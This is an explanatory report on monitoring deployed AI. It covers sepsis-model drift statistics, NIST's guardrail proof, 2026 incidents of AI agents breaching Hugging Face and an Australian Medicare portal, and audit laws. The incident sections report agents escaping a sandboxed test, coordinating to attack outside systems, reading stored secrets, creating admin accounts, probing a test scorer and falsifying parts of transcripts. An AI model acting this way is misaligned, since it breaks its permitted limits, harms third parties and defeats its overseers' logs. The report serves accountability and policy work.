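Suppose a hospital's model normally catches 80% of sepsis cases, and a change in the laboratory's data reduces this to 70%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula gives the number of confirmed cases it needs:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

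The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. A hospital that confirms ten cases a month would need 11 months. In that time the weaker model would miss about 11 patients whom the old one would have caught.

The formula assumes that the hospital knows the 80% baseline exactly. If the hospital has to estimate the baseline from its own cases, it needs about 230 cases before the change and 230 after it, and each set would take 23 months to collect. The formula also assumes that the hospital tests once, at the end. Checking every month at the same 5% level would produce many more false alarms.

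Larger failures can be detected sooner. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% would take fewer than 20 cases, or about two months. Pooling results also helps, since ten such hospitals could together confirm 109 cases in five weeks, but it works only if they all use the same version. Version 2 trains separately at each hospital, which makes its results harder to pool.

The Michigan hospital had no shortage of cases. With about 255 a month, it would have seen 109 in two weeks.

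A small hospital can get faster hints from data that don't require a diagnosis, such as the average score, the share of patients above the cutoff, or the number of missing laboratory results. With thousands of scores a day, a sudden change would be obvious. But the change could mean that the model has broken or that flu season has started, and the hospital needs confirmed outcomes to tell which. It should treat a sudden change as a reason to review records early.

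### Looking for rare harms

Sepsis is common enough that a random sample of records finds some. Many of the failures that worry chatbot operators are far rarer.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, and 20 of them are harmful. An automated monitor reads them all. It detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will therefore raise about 10,018 alerts, of which 18 are real:

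(20 × 0.9) + (999,980 × 0.01) ≈ 18 + 10,000 = 10,018

If the staff have time to review 500 of these alerts at random, they should expect to find about one harmful conversation, and there is a 40% chance that they will find none. An accurate description of this process, "We monitor every conversation and review 500 alerts," would still sound thorough.

| Monitor | Alerts | Real | Real ones expected in a random 500 |
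|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 10,018 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 10,020 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 1,018 | 18 | 8.8 |

Perfect detection barely helps, because false alarms take up nearly all of the reviewers' time. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level increases the number of real cases in the sample nearly tenfold. The operator could also hire more reviewers, or rank the alerts by severity and read the worst first. At two minutes an alert, one person would need about eight weeks to read all 10,018. A large hospital could afford that, but it is slow if the harm is still going on. Slow detection was also a problem when AI agents reached outside systems in 2026.

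Two harmful conversations raise no alert, and the random sampling that worked for sepsis would almost certainly miss them among 990,000 others. Patient complaints are probably a better way to find them, provided someone tells patients how to complain.

The calculation depends on how many conversations are harmful, which an operator doesn't normally know. The operator can still test the monitor by planting known examples. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 planted harmful conversations, the operator has a rough detection rate of 90%, but only for harms that resemble the planted ones.

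### What practitioners say is missing

The review by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is the broadest account of these difficulties. Two reviewers sorted comments from its three workshops and extracts from the 87 papers it covered into gaps, barriers and open questions.

The broadest complaint among workshop participants was that they lacked trusted standards. They often didn't know what to measure, and a measurement that suited one use might be worthless for another. Some mentioned the streetlight effect, which is the tendency to look where it is easiest to look. For example, a hospital might track its sepsis model's uptime instead of the cases the model misses.

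Organisations also struggle to share information. Developers often can't see how customers use their models, and customers can't see how the developers built them. Logs may contain personal data that nobody can share without consent. Participants saw few incentives to report incidents, and some didn't know where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Each of the six monitoring categories described earlier has its own problems. For functionality, the main ones are drift, missing baselines and missing reference answers, all of which affect the sepsis alert. For security, a model might behave well only while someone is monitoring it. How people interact with AI made up a larger share of the comments in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. This interaction mattered for the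 sepsis alert because doctors' orders were inputs to the model and the model's alerts prompted those orders.

The open questions also include who should fix the problems that monitoring finds, what should trigger a new evaluation, and how to divide the work between software and people. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The sepsis calculation suggests a partial answer. A computer can check its inputs every minute, but a hospital with ten cases a month needs about a year of data to learn anything reliable about missed cases. A rule should therefore set separate intervals for checking inputs and for evaluating missed cases.

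The review has limits as evidence. Its quotations come from notes, since nobody recorded the workshops, and two of the three workshops were invitation-only. It describes what informed people find difficult but doesn't measure how common each difficulty is, and it contains no guidance on what a hospital should do.

### NIST's mathematical argument

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a proof that it said supports moving from one-off security to continuous monitoring and updating. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, had published it in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. He said that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that keep an AI system within its operator's policy, can withstand every hostile prompt.

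*Robust AI Security and Alignment*, the earlier preprint (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which says that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. It uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns computer programs. The proof first assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A "checker" accepts a statement only if it is true and has a valid proof.

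1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. When it finds a prompt for which the checker accepts the statement, it outputs that prompt and stops.
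4. This program is short. It consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, and writing down even n = 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output a prompt that only longer programs can output. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. The statement is true of many prompts, but the checker can never confirm it for any of them.

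The conclusion is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, which measures how random the prompt is, not whether it is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. A filter can block a request for bomb instructions without any information about that length. The proof defines forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the system already stops every prompt the proof covers.

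The theorem can't imply that every guardrail has a prompt that gets past it, although both Vassilev and the NIST announcement draw that conclusion. A chatbot that refuses every request is useless, but it has a finite guardrail, so the theorem applies to it, and no prompt can get past that guardrail.

A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length, and its proof has two cases. In one, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, so the checker's failure to prove it is not a limitation. The other case repeats the first argument and has the same gap.

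The conclusion may still be true of useful chatbots, and there are better reasons to believe it. First, nobody can test every prompt. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 different prompts of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Vassilev makes the same point about the much longer prompts that real systems accept. He also describes how attackers exploit ambiguity, such as by hiding a request in a poem or a role-play. In the public competition described earlier, all 13 models failed at least once. This evidence supports repeated testing and doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

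The proof also gives no attack rate or timetable, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether to test monthly or yearly. It doesn't favour monitoring over other defences either, because Vassilev counts monitoring tools, including drift detection and audit trails, among the guardrails. If the theorem did show that every finite guardrail fails, it would show that every finite monitor fails too.

His practical advice is still sound. He recommends red teams that keep looking for new attacks, updates that block what they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack works. The aim is to make attacks not worth attempting. This wouldn't have helped with the sepsis model, which failed on ordinary patients without any hostile prompts.

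### Who has to check

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey of US hospitals. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated it for bias. Wong and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that hospitals commonly install such tools without checking them locally.

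The share may have risen since 2023. But the figures are probably too high, because the hospitals reported their own practices and an "evaluation" could be anything from a year-long study to a check of 20 records. Even a single evaluation before launch would count, though it would not be monitoring.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that support a clinician's decision, if the clinician can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software that analyses patient data to detect sepsis and alert staff is a device. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's first version for four years.

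The maker of a device generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That rule suits an infusion pump better than a model that needs regular retraining, so in December 2022 Congress created the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its planned changes, how it will test each one and what result it must achieve. Few other American rules require a company to state its pass mark before the test. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A plan for a sepsis model could, for example, allow retraining at each hospital as long as the new version catches at least 75% of cases in a test on recent patients.

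The rules for performance after release rely mostly on incident reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, generally within 30 days of learning about them. Hospitals have 10 working days. The FDA can also order companies to run surveillance studies for some higher-risk devices. No general rule requires the maker of a predictive model to measure how many cases the model misses in use, or to publish the result.

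Incident reports are a poor way to detect missed sepsis. When a patient dies of sepsis without an alert, the record looks like that of any other sepsis death, so nobody would think to blame the software. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases at Michigan by comparing the software's scores with patient outcomes.

The public evidence about Epic's model is now at the fourth level, since outsiders have tested both versions on real patients and published the results, although nobody set a pass mark first. That evidence covers only the hospitals studied. Version 2 is trained separately at each site, so a hospital that hasn't tested its own copy is still at the first level.

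## AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computer systems. Most of these agents were in testing or training rather than in products customers were using, so the incidents are limited evidence about deployed systems. Developers often switch off a product's safeguards for a test to see what the model can do without them. After one incident, OpenAI found that running its agents with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

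A hundredfold drop still leaves some risk, because a popular product runs far more often than a test does. The incidents are also good evidence of how long a developer takes to notice that its agent has broken into an outside system and to tell the system's owner. A hospital or benefits office that deploys an agent would partly depend on the agent's developer to do both.

### The Medicare statistics portal

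On 18 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in Australia. When a government portal with statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some data, the agent got in without authorisation. The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened next.

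| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 or 12 August | OpenAI discovers the access | 54 or 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
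| 24 September | The government tells the public | 98 |

The access happened early on 19 June Australian time, so the September figures are a day shorter when counted in local time. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives 11 August as the date of discovery, while Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

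OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. But the delays would have been just as long if the portal had held medical histories.

OpenAI found the agent's Medicare access in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, not through live monitoring. It began the review after its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July. Without that breach, OpenAI might have found the access much later or not at all.

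OpenAI's conduct over the next 30 days is harder to excuse, because it knew about a flaw in a government server that the server's owner did not know about and that anyone else could have used. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the break-in "not super-sophisticated". Services Australia took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the flaw, so it would probably have done so weeks earlier if OpenAI had emailed it in mid-August.

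The government was also slow. OpenAI had emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. By then, the agency's security chief was planning to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

#### The parliamentary hearing

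Kwon apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

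A company can notify affected organisations before it finishes checking and tell them what is still uncertain. Kwon conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information". Checking first still has some merit, since OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents by October and a mistaken warning could take up a small security team's weekend.

He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already said investigators would ask why government systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

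### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents reached the internet, coordinated through an improvised message board, and got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

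OpenAI's technical report describes three earlier occasions on which staff saw signs of trouble:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
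- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of a shared internal service. They rebuilt it, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The June alert is the most telling because the monitor worked. People investigated and let the test continue, a decision that a more sensitive monitor wouldn't have changed.

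Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the company's timeline as relayed by the blogger Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

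OpenAI's own alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, while agents were attacking its internal systems. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including access keys. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face and told the company.

### Who noticed first

Anthropic and Google had similar incidents, but much less public information is available about them. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the Claude breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A short Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May.

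| Event | Developer's detection | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 18 June | 11 or 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the government | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, connection made on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic tests, from April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown |
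| Google test, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took about 30 days to tell Services Australia, possibly because Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident and was looking for the culprit, while no one at Services Australia was investigating. The size of OpenAI's review may also have contributed to the delay. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but the difference in timing is a reason not to leave notification to the developer's discretion.

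Hugging Face, a technology company, caught the intruders within days. Most hospitals and benefits offices are probably more like Services Australia, which noticed nothing. A rule that relied on victims to detect agents would therefore work worst where the data is most sensitive.

### What OpenAI said about its monitoring

OpenAI's main safeguard against misbehaving agents is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts and flags anything suspicious. In August, the company said that before the Hugging Face breach it had monitored "many" training runs of its most advanced models and "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but it gave no percentages. None of these monitors ran on the tests that led to the breach, even though OpenAI had deliberately removed other safeguards from those tests.

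OpenAI has since changed several things:

- It requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by trial and reward, and all evaluations, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For models in its newer Astra class, the requirement covers all other use with tools as well.
- It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags something. The most severe alerts page them day or night.
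- If staff can't establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.
- It is building tools that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

These are improvements, especially the third, which reverses the presumption that let the test continue in June. If responders had followed it on 19 July, they would have paused the test at about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets. However, the two half-hour periods could add up to an hour, and an agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

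OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to improve detection of the same behaviour. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which largely determines how much harm reviewers find, as the earlier chatbot calculation showed.

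Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The reports of his evidence don't make clear whether the 48 hours began with the hack or with its discovery. In the Medicare case, the delay was 84 days from the hack but 30 days from its discovery.

### What outsiders could check

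OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and received more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI's technical report emphasises agents that tried to find or steal the answers to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hiding the answers more carefully might therefore not have stopped it.

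OpenAI limited the outside researchers' investigation to the period between 26 June and 13 July. The researchers did not examine the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before its release. The outside check is therefore evidence for what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not for OpenAI's account of who knew what in May or its claims about the new monitors.

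OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that this gave OpenAI "broad editorial control" and that nobody should call the report independent. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

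The critic overstates the case, because the researchers read raw transcripts and published a finding that doesn't match the company's emphasis. But OpenAI decided whether to invite anyone, when they came, and which weeks they could study. A public investigator might not need the company's invitation. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks.

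### Australia's response since October

The parliamentary committee sent early advice to Albanese on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review by its own agencies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports plans for a regulator that can impose large fines and for a duty to alert the government quickly when something goes wrong. The recommendation itself is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The published review sets no start date and creates no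 new duty (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Legislation is due in 2027.

The government released the review's recommendations but not the findings behind them. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the review had found the country's cyber defences to be strong. That may be true in general, but the portal's owner learned of the break-in only through an email from the intruder's developer, and the public can't see how the reviewers reconciled this with their conclusion.

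### Evidence, containment and notice clauses

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, two days after an OpenAI agent left the first note on the message board, and published a report in November. According to ExecutiveGov, the more than 400 participants identified problems that also arose in the OpenAI cases.

An AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident and need trustworthy records from when it happened. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. A rule on preserving evidence should therefore require at least one set of logs that the agents can't alter.

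Participants warned that ordinary security monitoring may miss an agent's unauthorised actions, and that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to several services. They wanted responders to be able to revoke an agent's credentials and permissions as well. Besides stopping the test on 20 July, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

The participants recommended purchasing contracts with audit rights, commitments to keep evidence, and requirements that vendors notify customers of incidents. These terms would help a hospital whose own chatbot misbehaves, but they would not have helped Services Australia or Hugging Face, which needed warning as victims whether or not they were OpenAI customers. Giving every affected organisation a right to be notified would require a law.

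That right also differs from the usual meaning of incident reporting. A presentation at the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), defines reporting as formal notification to a designated government body. A developer could report promptly to a regulator while the owner of the hacked server still did not know about the hack.

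### Time limits that a requirement could set

A requirement could set time limits for a developer to detect an agent's unauthorised access, notify the system's owner, and contain the agent. Each limit needs a defined start and end.

| Measure | Start and end | Medicare | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From access to the developer's discovery | 54 days | 9 days |
| Time to notify | From discovery to notice | 30 days | Same day |
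| Time to contain | From the first alert to the start of a shutdown | No alert reported | 5.5 hours, or 22 days |

The last cell has two values because the time to shutdown depends on which alert counts. The shutdown began 5.5 hours after the alert of 19 July, but 22 days after the alert of 27 June, which responders had traced to the same kind of test. If the time is measured only from when staff decide that an alert is serious, a developer can meet almost any limit by deciding slowly. It should be measured from the first alert, even if staff later dismiss that alert.

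If the notification deadline starts at discovery, as it does in the EU's Code of Practice, the 54 days before OpenAI found the Medicare access don't count, so a notification rule would also need a duty to search. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. A smaller company couldn't afford that, so the duty would have to depend on the developer's size and the risk its agents pose. Australia may offer some protection from penalties to companies that report in time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of another outlet's article. That protection would make searching less risky.

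The limit on detection time is the hardest to enforce, because a developer can't measure how long a breach went undetected until someone finds it. A developer could instead have its red team stage breaches against dummy systems and measure how long the monitor takes to page someone. Even a few of these tests would provide a measured detection time, which neither OpenAI report includes for its new monitors.

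OpenAI's new practices suggest starting values for the other two limits. A rule could require developers to pause an agent within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they can show the alert is false, and to notify the owner of an affected system within 48 hours of the first evidence. The notice should go to a named security contact and count only once someone acknowledges it, and the developer should keep trying until then. Public agencies would have to publish a contact who answers at weekends.

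Short limits would sometimes make developers interrupt harmless tests and send mistaken warnings. That might not be worthwhile for a routine experiment, but it seems justified when the developer has removed the safeguards and told the model to break into software.

The public evidence about the agents' behaviour at Hugging Face comes close to the fourth level because outsiders inspected the transcripts. It falls short because OpenAI set the scope of their inspection and nobody had set a pass mark. The evidence about OpenAI's new monitoring and about the Anthropic and Google tests is still at the first level.

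## Independent audits, from New York hiring tools to frontier AI developers

OpenAI decided whether outsiders could investigate the Hugging Face breach and which weeks they could study. A law can take such decisions away from a company by requiring an independent audit. New York City was the first place to do this for commercial AI. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. Illinois has passed an audit requirement for the largest AI developers, but it doesn't start until 2028, so much of the evidence on how these requirements work comes from New York.

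### What the city requires

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or selects job applicants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers who use such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

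A bias audit is neither red-teaming nor monitoring, because nobody tries to make the tool fail and a yearly calculation won't reveal a change the following month. The law did make a specific test compulsory, but hardly anyone checked that employers had done it.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The rates were much the same among the 267 employers that had openings in New York at the time. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

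These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore buy the same software, and only the one that gives the score more weight than the interview would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone. Federal agencies have similar discretion over the "high-impact" label, but they must publish a summary of their reasons when they decide that a presumed high-impact use doesn't qualify.

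A missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, hasn't found an auditor, or has posted the report on a page that is hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another company used its tools only for jobs outside New York.

Some employers may also have kept bad results private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market would fall below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then didn't post it. This could be rational, because a single continuing violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a much more expensive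 discrimination case.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report a larger search, which found 116 audits by November 2024, published by employers, software vendors and auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one. They also found that missing demographic data could often turn an acceptable result into a poor one.

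Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 176 of 400 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.88. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool selects 40 of them. If all 200 were women, the women's selection rate would be 36% and the ratio 0.72. The true figure probably lies in between, but a reader who sees only the 0.88 would have no reason to doubt it.

According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York City's rules leave open how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect and how they should interpret it.

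### The Comptroller checks the city's work

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". City staff had identified one problem when they reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

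One company can have several violations, so the 17 violations may involve fewer than 17 of the 32 companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted their results. Their employer sells these audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the figures come from the Comptroller.

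All 32 companies were on researchers' lists of employers with published audits. The city had therefore checked only employers that had made some attempt to comply, and could not have found one that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

For everyone else, the city relied on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even with a perfect hotline, few rejected applicants would know that a tool had scored them or that the tool needed an audit.

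The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though its methods could hardly have produced such evidence. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

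Sam Levine has since become the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department's record $131.5 million settlement that month concerned pay for delivery workers. The division should be able to assess bias audits properly if the department assigns it that task.

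### Illinois and the other frontier laws

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, in July 2026. The act avoids part of New York City's coverage problem by using numerical thresholds. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company can't change a model's computing total by rewriting its hiring policy, though outsiders can't always see that total.

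*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's main duties. The developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every year, an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls. The audit report must explain each deviation.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious attack or crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that gave wrong dosing advice to 200 patients on separate occasions would not meet this definition.

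Cooley (2026) sees the audit as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work as intended. That is fair, but developers choose the thresholds in their own frameworks, so a developer with lenient thresholds could follow its framework faithfully and get a clean report.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are much like Illinois's law but lack its audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also reserved AI regulation to the state, so Chicago probably can no longer pass its own version of Local Law 144.

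The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord's request that companies "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could therefore choose an evaluator, who might test one model for one danger without checking whether the company follows its own policies.

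The table gives the position in December 2026.

| | Local Law 144 | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Annual bias audit of hiring tools | Annual audit of compliance and internal controls | Publish and follow a safety framework; no audit | Publish and follow a safety framework; no audit | Internal controls and an outside auditor or evaluator |
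| Auditor's independence | No financial stake in the employer or the result | Independent third party with frontier safety expertise | Not applicable | Not applicable | "Independent", but the company chooses |
| Auditor's access | Not defined | Rules in the act | Not applicable | Not applicable | Largely up to the company |
| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | Redacted report and summary within 30 days | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Largely up to the company |
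| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Start | Enforced since July 2023 | Audits from January 2028 | In force since January 2026 | January 2027 | Signed September 2026 |

Even the $3 million penalty is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of a company that SB 315 covers. Publication of the audit will probably influence developers more than the fine will.

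Two California bills from 2025 deal with auditors. SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to verify developers' safety work, though developers would not have to use them. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would require developers to commission an audit, and neither was law when Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) was published. That paper found no counterpart to the Illinois audit in California or New York. A register like AB 1405's could still help Illinois, which needs competent auditors by 2028.

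### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will respond within 30 minutes to every severe alert about a misbehaving agent. An auditor could reach four different conclusions about this promise, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. **The document exists.** The auditor reads the framework and finds the promise in it.
2. **Staff followed the procedure.** The auditor picks an alert and confirms from the logs that someone responded in time.
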